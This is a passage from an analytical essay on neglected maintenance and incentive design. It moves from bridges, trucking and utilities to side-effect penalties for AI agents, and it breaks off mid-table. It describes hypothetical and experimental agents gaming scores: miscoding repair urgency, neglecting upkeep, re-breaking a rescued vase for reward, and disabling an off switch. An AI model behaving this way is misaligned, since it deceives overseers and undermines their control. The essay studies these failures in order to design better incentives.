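| Navy steam traps | $1 spent | At least $3 of steam saved | 3 or more |
| New York City bridges | $20 million saved by cutting it | $300 million for early replacement | 15 |
| Irrigation canals in Pakistan | $1 spent on operation and maintenance | $11 to $26 of benefits | 11 to 26 |

These ratios measure different things. The Navy's is based on wasted fuel, and the canals' is based on benefits such as larger harvests. Only the New York figure compares skipped maintenance with a later replacement, which is what the popular claim is about. All three are more than 35 years old, and the committee took them from other publications. It may have picked them because they were striking.

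A ratio also means little unless we know when the later cost comes due. For an owner who discounts the future by 5 percent a year, spending $1 now to avoid paying $3 later is worthwhile only if the $3 would come due within about 22 years. At the New York ratio of 15, maintenance would be worthwhile even if the later cost came due in 55 years.

Later sources are more cautious. In 2012 the National Research Council wrote that a modest investment can lead to longer-term savings "in some cases", and gave examples such as protective coatings that prevent corrosion. GAO says that premature replacement "can be" much more expensive than timely repair. At Minot, the pavement where B-52 bombers park is more than 30 years past its expected life, and officials estimate that the base has spent about $3.5 million patching it. They think the delay has made replacement less cost-efficient. But postponing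 a major paving job for decades also saves money, so the cost of the patches alone does not prove that waiting was a mistake.

The claim is most believable where a cheap job protects something expensive, such as clearing a drain to protect a bridge leg, or where a fault continuously wastes money. It is least believable for parts that fail at random, because maintaining them early may not prevent any failures.

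Owners can estimate the cost of delaying repairs to a particular asset instead of relying on a general ratio. The 2012 National Academies committee pointed to models that predict how long components will last, including one from the US Army Corps of Engineers that calculates the cost of postponing repairs. But in April 2025 the Department of Energy gave GAO a rough analysis showing that predictive models for all of its buildings and structures would cost more than they saved. Cheaper AI forecasting could change that result if the department had the necessary data.

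### Budget decisions by people and by agents

Drawing lessons about AI from these cases may seem unfair, because an AI manager can only report a defect and wait if people refuse to pay for the repair.

That is largely true of the federal buildings. Senior Air Force officials told Congress in 2021 that their department had chosen to accept the risk of spending less on buildings than it needed to. GAO explains that GSA collects rent from the agencies in its buildings, but Congress limits how much of that money GSA may spend each year. Congress must also approve any repair project of about $4 million or more, and GSA's head, Ed Forst, blames such rules for delays that raise costs (The Real Deal's *Fed real estate portfolio needs nearly 26b in maintenance* (2026)). A more capable manager, human or AI, could not spend money that Congress had withheld.

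Although the Defense Department accepted the risk of underfunding maintenance, GAO found that it had not fully determined the effects on its missions or personnel. The decision therefore doesn't qualify as a sensible policy of running buildings to failure, which would require weighing those effects.

The objection fits Fern Hollow less well. Money was short. Pittsburgh spent about $1.2 million inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges in the four years from 2018 to 2021, less than it spent in a single year after the collapse. But from June 2019 the city had a contract for bridge maintenance and repair, which it used to fix urgent structural problems on other bridges. The city chose those jobs over repairing the legs at Fern Hollow based on how inspectors had classified the damage. An AI system that only ranks repairs could make the same mistake without controlling any money.

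Managers on military bases make similar choices within their budgets. At Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, housing officials found suspected mold in a barracks closet in late 2023 and asked the maintenance office to test it. The office declined because of the cost of the test and any cleanup. The housing officials closed two rooms, and the suspected mold was still there in February 2026. An agent that paid for repairs from its own budget could have the same reason not to look for defects.

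An agent that controls the budget makes these choices itself. Suppose Pittsburgh had given an agent its bridge budget and scored it on whether it completed repairs coded 0 or 1, the ones PennDOT tracked. At Fern Hollow, the agent could have earned a perfect score while the bridge's legs rusted through. If it also assigned the codes, it could have raised its score by coding expensive repairs as 2.

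Such an agent could also do much better than the city did. It could pay someone to clean a drain the week it clogged, without waiting for the next budget, and it could compare the price of cleaning with that of a new bridge leg. Its incentive to do so would depend on whether its score included the later cost.

People would also find it harder to see what the agent had decided. The Defense Department tells Congress in its budget documents what percentage of the model's recommended maintenance funding it is requesting, so Congress can object or add money. An agent that moves small sums between hundreds of jobs might not produce a comparable figure unless the owner asks for one.

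An owner could set aside maintenance money that the agent may not spend on anything else. The companies that the 2012 committee interviewed paid for legally required repairs from outside their ordinary maintenance accounts, because the penalties for skipping them could far exceed the cost of the work. If a bridge owner likewise reserved money for drains and corrosion, the agent could not free up money for its other projects by skipping that work. But the agent would also have no reason to make sure the work was done well, so someone would still have to check the drains.

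## Rewarding output without measuring care: trucks, power lines and nuclear plants

Pennsylvania produced tracking reports only for the most urgent bridge repairs, and Pittsburgh left most of the others undone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general model of such behaviour, in which workers have several duties and their employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a factory worker makes goods on a machine and also has to look after it. If the employer pays by the piece, the worker may make more goods but treat the machine badly.

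Evidence from trucking and electricity networks mostly fits the model. Nuclear plants look like an exception, because plant safety did not visibly worsen when the plants passed to owners with a much stronger incentive to produce electricity.

### A worker with two tasks

Suppose a worker spends t₁ hours a day running a machine and t₂ hours caring for it. Each hour of running makes goods worth $20 to the owner. The first hour of care prevents $60 of wear, the second prevents $30, and further care achieves nothing. The owner can count the goods but can't see the wear. The accounts don't show it either. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that most accounting systems write assets down on a fixed schedule based on their original cost. A well-kept machine and an abused one therefore have the same value in the books.

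The worker is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage, but each hour beyond that is more tiring than the last. For a day of t₁ + t₂ hours, we can put the cost of this tiredness at 2.5(t₁ + t₂ − 8)² dollars. The owner can also pay a bonus of *a* dollars for each hour's worth of goods. The worker then chooses the hours that maximise

a·t₁ − 2.5(t₁ + t₂ − 8)²

Care earns the worker nothing in this formula, so any bonus, however small, leads the worker to spend every hour running the machine and none on care. The worker stops at 8 + a/5 hours, when the tiredness from working longer would outweigh the extra pay. Without a bonus, the worker doesn't mind how the eight hours are divided, so the owner can ask for six hours of running the machine and two of care.

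| Bonus per hour of output | Hours running | Hours of care | Value of goods | Wear prevented | Cost of tiredness | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | $120 | $90 | $0 | $210 |
| $1 | 8.2 | 0 | $164 | $0 | $0.10 | $164 |
| $10 | 10 | 0 | $200 | $0 | $10 | $190 |
| $20 | 12 | 0 | $240 | $0 | $40 | $200 |

The total leaves out wages and bonuses, which only move money between the owner and the worker. With a $20 bonus, the total is $10 lower than under the fixed wage, even though the machine makes twice as many goods. An owner who looked only at the goods would miss this loss. The $1 bonus is the worst of the four because it ends all care and adds hardly any work.

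No other bonus does better than $20, so the owner should pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result for cases where the employer owns the machine, nobody can measure the care, and both tasks are valuable enough. If the two hours of care prevented only $70 of wear instead of $90, the fixed wage would produce $190 and the $20 bonus $200, so the owner would do better to pay the bonus and let the machine wear out.

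### When stronger pay for output does no harm

Care collapses so suddenly in this example because an hour of either task is equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases where the two tasks compete less directly. If we ignore risk, the best bonus is

a = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the owner of one more hour of output, and B₂ is the value of one more hour of care. The two C terms describe how tiring the worker finds the tasks in combination. Their ratio is the number of hours of care the owner loses for each extra hour of output.

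Let B₁ be $20 and B₂ be $30. If an extra hour of output displaces half an hour of care, the best bonus is 20 − 15, or $5. If it displaces none, the best bonus is the full $20. The tasks may also help each other. An operator who is running the machine can hear a bearing start to grind and oil it. If an extra hour of output brought an extra half-hour of care, the best bonus would be 20 + 15, or $35, which is more than the output is worth because the bonus also buys care.

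Paying a worker by the number of goods produced encourages care only if care becomes easier for the worker or raises that number. If care only makes the output more valuable to the owner, the worker has no incentive to provide it. A worker on piece rates will oil a machine without being asked if it would otherwise jam the same afternoon, but piece rates give no such reason if the jam would come in three years, after the worker has left.

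The result also changes if the worker owns the machine, because the $60 and the $30 then go to the worker. With $20 for each hour of output, the worker does two hours of care and ten of running, and the total rises to $250, the highest possible. Strong pay for output is even desirable here, since an owner who earned little from the goods might spend too much time on care.

When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King showed this pattern. They owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

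The drawback of ownership is that a machine can lose value for reasons unrelated to its care, such as a fall in demand for what it makes. A cautious worker would want a lot of money to accept that risk, and the more the machine's value swings, the better the fixed wage looks.

### Who owns the truck

A long-distance truck driver works out of the employer's sight. Driving fast and braking hard can save the driver time, but it wears out the truck. Drivers pay for that wear only if they own the truck.

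On-board computers, which spread through American trucking from the late 1980s, let companies see how their drivers handled the trucks. In the two-task model, a company that can measure care can reward it directly, and no longer needs the driver to own the truck. Baker and Hubbard (2004) tested this in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*. They found that drivers owned their trucks more often on long hauls than on short ones, and that driver ownership fell with the adoption of computers, particularly on long hauls.

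This fits the model, but companies chose which trucks to equip, and they might have installed computers mainly in trucks they planned to own anyway. Two other findings make that explanation less convincing. In the 2000 version of the study, drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with a computer than without one, so measurement seems to have improved care even where ownership stayed the same. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, used data from 1987 to 1997 to separate the effects of the computers' functions. Functions that improved drivers' incentives shifted hauls towards shippers' own fleets, while functions that helped dispatchers match trucks to loads shifted hauls towards hired carriers. A general trend towards company ownership would not explain these opposite effects.

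Baker and Hubbard argue that driver ownership also made bargaining between drivers and carriers more expensive. A company that fitted computers to its trucks could therefore avoid that bargaining without giving up careful driving.

The computers recorded a cause of wear but did not measure the wear itself. They could show a company that a driver had been gentle with the brakes, but the company still had to inspect the brakes to know how much life they had left.

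### Power lines under a price cap

An electricity distributor can save money by trimming fewer trees near its lines and employing fewer repair crews. Under traditional American regulation, it has limited reason either to do this maintenance or to skip it. Regulators set prices to cover the company's costs, and it earns its profit on capital investments, "not on tree trimming", as Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* puts it.

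Incentive regulation makes skipping maintenance more attractive. Regulators typically cap a power company's prices or revenue for some years and let it keep most of what it saves, according to *Acting on Performance-Based Regulation*, a 2000 article in *The Electricity Journal*. This is meant to reward efficiency, but skipping a dollar of tree trimming raises profit as much as cutting a dollar of waste. Many plans therefore add reliability standards, often with financial incentives for meeting them.

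Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010), in *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution*, compared 78 US utilities from 1993 to 1999. Power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, but quality standards offset the increase. We would expect this from the two-task model, because the standards add an incentive for service quality that the price cap alone leaves out. But states did not choose their form of regulation at random, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

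Larger changes followed quality regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean. Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, used data from 143 distributors between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average time customers spent without power fell by 40 percent, and the number of interruptions per customer fell by 45 percent. Much else can change in a power network over 16 years, so the incentives may not explain all of the improvement. In Ontario, by contrast, reliability appears to have declined after ten years of incentive regulation, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009), though a single province's record can't show what would have happened without it.

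The evidence from telephone companies is more mixed. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, studied US companies from 1991 to 2002. Under incentive regulation, companies installed new lines faster, customers reported fewer faults and satisfaction was higher. But companies met fewer of their installation commitments and took longer to fix reported faults. One possible reason is that a new line brings in revenue, whereas a customer waiting for a repair usually keeps paying. The drop in reported faults is harder to explain by general neglect, and suggests that stronger incentives can improve some kinds of upkeep while weakening others.

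Outages are also a late sign of poor maintenance. A distributor that stops replacing old poles may see no increase in power cuts for years, so the damage could easily fail to show up in seven years of data. A standard based on outages gives the company a reason to keep enough repair crews, but much less reason to replace a pole that will probably last until the plan ends. Britain's regulator has tried to address this by measuring the condition of the network.

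### Why the nuclear plants did not get worse

In the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that almost half of the country's 103 reactors went from regulated utilities to independent producers. The utilities had charged prices based on their costs, but the new owners sold power at market prices, so every extra hour of generation earned them money. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety.

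Unplanned automatic shutdowns were already falling across the industry, from over 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A simple comparison of safety before and after the sales would therefore have shown an improvement under almost any owner. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) instead compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that stayed with utilities. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affect both groups equally.

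Safety improved more at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Safety improved even though the reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total, and the extra running time could have led to more accidents.

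Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained the plants better because an unsafe plant loses money. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so the owner earns a large profit each day it runs and loses that profit if a safety problem keeps it closed. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day after running costs, and a $2 million repair would reduce the chance of a 60-day shutdown by five percentage points. The repair prevents an expected loss of $3 million, so an owner who cares only about profit will pay for it. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less to lose from the shutdown.

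In this case, care raises the output that earns the owner money, so paying more for output need not reduce care. But this link depends on a regulator closing unsafe plants, because many safety problems would not immediately stop a reactor from generating power. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, and that an owner might skip repairs at a plant due to close soon. If the reactor in the example had only 30 days left to run, the same repair would prevent an expected loss of at most $1.5 million, and the owner would save money by skipping it.

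A later study, Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), weakened the evidence for an improvement. When they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned emergency shutdowns, the estimated effect of the sales became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. With about 50 unplanned shutdowns a year among 104 reactors, a couple of unusual years can change the result substantially. It seems more prudent to conclude that there was no visible deterioration than that selling the plants made them safer.

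Even that conclusion covers only measurable kinds of safety. An unplanned shutdown costs the owner money immediately, so a profit-seeking owner has the most reason to prevent that kind of failure. A backup pump that would fail in an emergency costs the owner nothing until the emergency comes. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that limits on owners' liability give them too little reason to prevent one. Hausman's dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, contains an earlier version of the study and describes the effect of private cost-cutting on quality and on other people as "highly context-dependent".

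Northeast Utilities, a New England company, shows how the link between safety and profit can fail. From the mid-1980s, it tried to become the region's cheapest supplier even though its nuclear plants were expensive. According to MacAvoy and Rosenthal's book about the company, executives whose bonuses depended on short-term income cut spending on operating and maintaining those plants. A long shutdown would still have hurt the shareholders, but an executive could collect several years of bonuses before one happened.

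### An agent that never gets tired

Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model concerns traits that an AI agent lacks, such as fatigue, a preference for leisure and the need for extra pay to work longer hours. But the agent still faces a conflict between output and care because it has to allocate crew hours, money and the time when equipment can be out of service.

Suppose an agent, instead of the worker, decides how to divide a technician's eight-hour day between production and care of the machine. If its reward is the value of the goods, it will assign all eight hours to production. This yields $160 of goods and no care, for a total value of $160, whereas six hours of production and two of care would have been worth $210. The machine goes without upkeep even though effort is no burden to the agent.

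Such an agent would have less reason to skip checks than repairs. Reading sensor data takes a little computing and uses up some of the limited text a language model can consider at once. Replacing a worn bearing takes a technician and a spare part, and the machine has to be stopped. We might therefore expect AI agents to know about more defects than human managers do, and still leave many of them unrepaired.

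The economists' main remedy, weaker pay for output, doesn't work for an agent trained entirely on a score. A human worker on a fixed wage has no reason to favour production and will divide the day as the owner asks. If an owner cuts the agent's reward from $20 to $1 for each hour of output, every plan scores a twentieth as much, and the plan with no care still scores highest. If the reward is zero, all plans score the same and the agent can't learn which is better.

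A language-model agent that works from written instructions can be closer to the worker on a fixed wage. If nobody trains it on the production figures, it may reserve two hours for care when the owner tells it to. Further training on output could weaken that habit. Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from a model's earlier behaviour, and the strength of the reward then matters again.

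Ownership is harder to copy with an AI agent. The machine's owner could add its change in value to the agent's score, and in one way this would be easier than making a worker buy the machine. Developers usually train agents to maximise average reward, so nobody has to compensate the agent for the risk that the machine loses value through bad luck. But a driver who owns a truck needs no one to measure its condition, because the driver will pay the repair bills and eventually sell the truck. The trucking industry could therefore avoid measuring care by letting drivers own their trucks. The owner of an AI agent needs a measurement whether they reward care directly or imitate ownership, as with the handover charge for the pump.

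Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer may do best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weaker ones. This is easy to try with software. An owner could have one agent schedule production and another look after the machines, with its own technicians and the authority to stop a machine for servicing. Without that authority, the production agent could keep every machine running, and the technicians would be unable to service them. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks are hard to separate. For example, an agent that sets a truck's speed also affects how fast the tyres wear, even if another agent is responsible for changing them.

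The explanation for the nuclear plants applies most directly to AI agents, because it depends on lost output and not on anything specific to people. An agent scored on deliveries has a reason to maintain a van's engine if a breakdown would stop deliveries within its horizon. An owner could strengthen that reason by letting an inspector take unsafe vans off the road and counting the lost deliveries against the agent. Like the nuclear regulator, the inspector would make neglect reduce output sooner, so even an agent with a fairly short horizon might take it into account.

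The office-block agent would have a similar reason to maintain the chillers, because a breakdown brings complaints on the first hot day. But the owner would still have to add a roof inspection that counts towards the agent's score.

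## Why penalties for side effects do not by themselves produce upkeep

An owner could add a roof inspection to the office-block agent's score, but would then have to do the same for the drains, the window seals and everything else that decays. AI researchers face a similar problem with damage, because nobody can list everything an agent should avoid breaking. One approach is to penalize an agent for its side effects in general. The most common form of this penalty doesn't lead agents to maintain things, because a roof that decays by itself doesn't count as something the agent has changed. Some versions even penalize the agent for maintaining the roof.

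### How a side-effect penalty works

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step, which leaves

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between the two states, and β is the weight on that difference. An agent crossing a room will then walk around a vase, because breaking it would reduce the total reward more than the detour would. The agent will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

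Their measure of the difference, relative reachability, is based on what the agent can still bring about:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. The "max" counts gains as zero. A variant uses the absolute difference instead, which penalizes gains as well as losses.

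The usual choice of s′ is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing.

### A roof that decays by itself

None of the papers on these methods uses a roof as an example, so the roof figures below come from applying the published formulas to a simple case.

Suppose the roof's condition runs from 10 (new) to 0 (ruined) and falls by one point a year unless the crew maintains it. Maintenance keeps the condition where it is but can't restore a lost point. A roof in condition 10 can therefore still end up in any of the 11 states, but after two years without maintenance it is in condition 8 and can only end up in the 9 states from 8 down to 0.

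After two years, the roof is in condition 8 if the agent neglected it and condition 10 if the agent maintained it. The table shows the value of d for each case.

| Baseline | The penalty counts | Neglected roof | Maintained roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Any difference | 0 | 0.18 |
| Starting state | Either | 0.18 | 0 |

Under the inaction baseline, the comparison roof is also in condition 8. The neglectful agent's roof matches it, so that agent's penalty is zero, however large β is. The other agent has kept two conditions reachable that would otherwise have been lost. A penalty on losses does not count this, while a penalty on any difference is 2/11, or 0.18. The latter penalty grows as the imaginary neglected roof gets worse, reaching 0.45 after five years of good maintenance.

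The losses-only penalty is zero for the maintained roof only if R does not depend on how long it takes to reach a state. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which the 2018 experiments also used, the agent receives a penalty of about 0.016 for the maintained roof. This is because a sound roof takes longer to become a ruin, and the formula counts being able to reach a ruin quickly as an ability worth keeping. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would remove this oddity but would not penalize neglect.

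### Why not compare with the starting state?

In the last row of the table, the baseline is the state of the building when the agent took over. The agent receives a penalty of 0.18 for neglect and none for maintenance, as an owner would want. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to prevent every other lasting change. If contractors arrive to demolish an old shed, the agent can avoid a penalty by stopping them.

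Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal. Scores ran from 0 for the behaviour the designers wanted to avoid to 1 for the best behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. With the inaction baseline, it left the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

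The inaction baseline caused a different problem in another test. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An agent rewarded for each completed roof repair could have a similar reason to undo its work.

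The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. But skipping roof maintenance is doing nothing, so this baseline does not penalize neglect in any year.

### When preserving the roof costs the agent reward

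The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. The designer doesn't have to know which goals matter, because breaking things tends to hinder many goals at once. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

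If the agent does nothing, the two Q terms are identical and the penalty is zero. Turner and colleagues list this among the baseline's advantages. For the roof, it means that neglect incurs no penalty even when one of the other goals is to keep the roof in good condition. Suppose the only such goal earns points equal to the roof's condition each year, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9. If the agent maintains a new roof this year, it could collect 100 points in total, compared with 91 if it skips this year. Maintenance therefore changes its ability to achieve the goal by 9 points, and the agent is penalized for that change even though maintenance serves the goal. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 9/91, or about 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task in the paper's tests.

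Penalizing only losses of ability would end this penalty on maintenance, but Turner and colleagues also penalized gains because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. In their test, the versions that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the full method left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes.

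### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. The agent earns it for leaving the world in a state where it could carry out other tasks later:

extra reward = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if task i would take n steps from state s, and zero if the task is impossible from there, where γ is the discount factor. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

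In the roof example, there are 11 equally likely future tasks, each of which is to have the roof in a different one of the 11 conditions, and γ is 0.99. The table gives the sum in the formula after two years.

| Version | Neglected roof | Maintained roof |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Inaction baseline | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The version with no baseline rewards maintenance, because tasks that need a roof in condition 9 or 10 stay possible. But in the sushi test it also led the agent to take the customer's food, since eaten sushi is no use for future tasks. To prevent this, the 2020 paper adds a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and gives the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible under that policy. The agent then gets no credit for keeping conditions 9 and 10 possible, and it loses a little because a sound roof is further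 from the worse conditions.

This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the roof. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, no course of action earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy. They wanted a guarantee against interference, which they define as departing from the baseline for any purpose other than the current task. By that definition, roof work is interference if the agent's task is to save energy. The theorem that rules out interfering with the customer's sushi also implies that, when the baseline is inaction, the extra reward alone can never make upkeep worthwhile.

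The 2020 paper accepts that doing nothing can lead to bad outcomes, but says these "don't count as side effects of the agent's actions". The methods therefore work as intended when they do not penalize neglect.

Penalties for side effects can still prompt an agent to deal with damage that it sets in motion. In one of the paper's examples, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Comparing the result with a world in which the agent never acted gives it a reason to close the door. The stepwise baseline doesn't, because once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more. An agent that sends a technician through a roof hatch could likewise have a reason to get the hatch closed, but not to clear leaves that fell on their own.

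### Early experiments and SafeLife

The early tests used reinforcement-learning agents in small worlds. In a 2020 puzzle with two boxes, an agent with no extra reward pushed both into positions from which it could not recover them. Adding a future-task reward reduced these side effects from 2 per episode to 0 when the reward was calculated exactly, and to 0.53 when a neural network approximated it.

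Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move or die. Agents earned points for creating or removing certain patterns, but none for green patterns nearby. On one creation task, agents with no penalty achieved 48 percent of the possible performance and caused 35 percent of the possible damage to green patterns. A moderate penalty for changing the starting state cut performance to 42 percent and damage to 21 percent. Doubling the penalty cut performance to 27 percent and damage to 13 percent.

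The same penalty increased side effects on boards where some cells kept producing new yellow patterns. In a removal task on those boards, even a mild penalty raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91 (the maximum is 1), because agents destroyed the new growth to restore the original board, a more complex version of the sushi problem.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that attainable utility preservation did better. On four SafeLife tasks, an agent with this penalty had about 28, 39, 63 and 75 percent of the side effects of the same kind of agent without it. It also earned 11 percent more reward on the task with the 39 percent figure. With a very strong penalty, the agent stopped moving.

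We can't tell from these results whether such agents would maintain anything. SafeLife scores side effects by comparing the final board with what would have happened without the agent. An agent that never moves therefore gets the best possible score, apart from random variation, and an agent that protected a green pattern from natural destruction would get a worse score.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

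More recent work mostly keeps inaction as the reference point. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes only harmful changes, so it would not penalize an agent for neglecting the roof. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner's penalty to language-model agents, using scores from separate overseers and a cautious default action, such as doing nothing or deferring.

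Tests of language-model agents that use office software have a similar blind spot. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent changed something without authorisation in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The benchmark defines collateral damage as the changes an agent made minus the changes the user had authorised. An omission can make the agent miss the task's goal, but it never counts as damage. Unrequested help does count, so an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage causes damage if it also comments on the linked incident ticket. The same rule would apply to an agent that answers a tenant's complaint about a draught and also opens a work order for a roof leak it noticed. This default is sensible when an agent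 manages other people's calendars. But if developers trained a building-management agent to minimise this measure, they would discourage it from starting any maintenance that nobody had asked for. If the owner authorised roof work in advance, the work would no longer count as damage, but the measure would still give the agent no reason to do it.

Other safeguards focus on actions that are hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should sometimes abstain because a sent message or a completed payment may be impossible to take back. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's use of software tools by whether someone could reverse the result, and gives zero to actions that irreversibly use something up. Fitting a new bearing uses up a spare part, so a safeguard of this kind might discourage the repair but would not discourage waiting, even though waiting can also do permanent damage.

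### A baseline that includes routine upkeep

Researchers have noticed that inaction is a weak baseline for driving. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that if a car's baseline is to do nothing, letting go of the wheel may seem to be the least disruptive choice. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the baseline for a car on a winding road should be to follow the road.

For a building, the equivalent is a baseline in which a caretaker does the routine maintenance, so the comparison roof stays in condition 10. With a losses-only penalty, the agent is penalized 0.18 after two years of neglect and nothing if it maintains the roof. The agent also has no reason to stop the contractors from demolishing the shed, because they demolish it in the baseline too. This baseline gives the agent the right incentive for the roof without the interference that the starting-state baseline causes.

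The penalty still has to outweigh what the agent saves by skipping upkeep. With a stepwise caretaker baseline, each skipped year adds β/11 to the agent's penalty. In the earlier office-block example, skipping a year of roof care saved $3,000 of energy, so β would have to be worth more than $33,000. Setting β too high is less harmful than with an inaction baseline, because the agent at least looks after the building. With an inaction baseline, a very large penalty can produce an agent that does nothing, as in SafeLife.

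It is hard to specify the caretaker an agent should be compared with. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that a better baseline can be hard to define for tasks in general, and they left the choice to future work in their 2020 paper. An older definition by Armstrong and Levinstein, which treats inaction as a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, might provide one. If the agent replaced a human caretaker, that world would probably still contain someone who clears the drains. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, which judges an agent against one that always hands its decisions to a person. Under either comparison, though, the agent would not be penalized for neglecting what that person neglects. An agent compared with Pittsburgh's management of the Fern Hollow Bridge, for example, could have ignored the bridge's legs without penalty.

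An owner who can write down the whole routine might just tell the agent to follow it. A baseline is more flexible because the agent may reach the same condition more cheaply, or skip an overhaul that would have achieved nothing. But with a baseline, the owner needs a way to measure or predict the condition of the roof. Holtman's penalty in the car factory needed no caretaker because it specified one ability to protect.

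### Learning from a well-kept building

An agent might also work out what needs care from the state it finds the building in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If there is an unbroken vase in the middle of a room, people have probably been walking around it.

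Suppose an agent takes over a six-year-old building with a roof still in condition 10. An owner who cared about the roof would have kept it in that condition with a probability of, say, 90 percent. An owner who didn't care might have had the work done in any given year with a probability of one half, and so in all six years with a probability of 1 in 64. If the agent starts with even odds, it should now be 98 percent confident that the owner cares. For a one-year-old building, the same calculation gives only 64 percent.

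Shah and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this reasoning. They consider everything a person might have done before the robot arrived, and find the reward function that makes the present state most probable. They then add that inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

One test is a small maintenance problem in which a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. In the harder version, the specified reward is only for standing at a purple door. The table shows what each type of agent did.

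| Agent | Result in the harder version |
|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Let the train run out of power |
| Penalty for any change from the starting state | Let the train run out of power |
| Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | Let the train run out of power |
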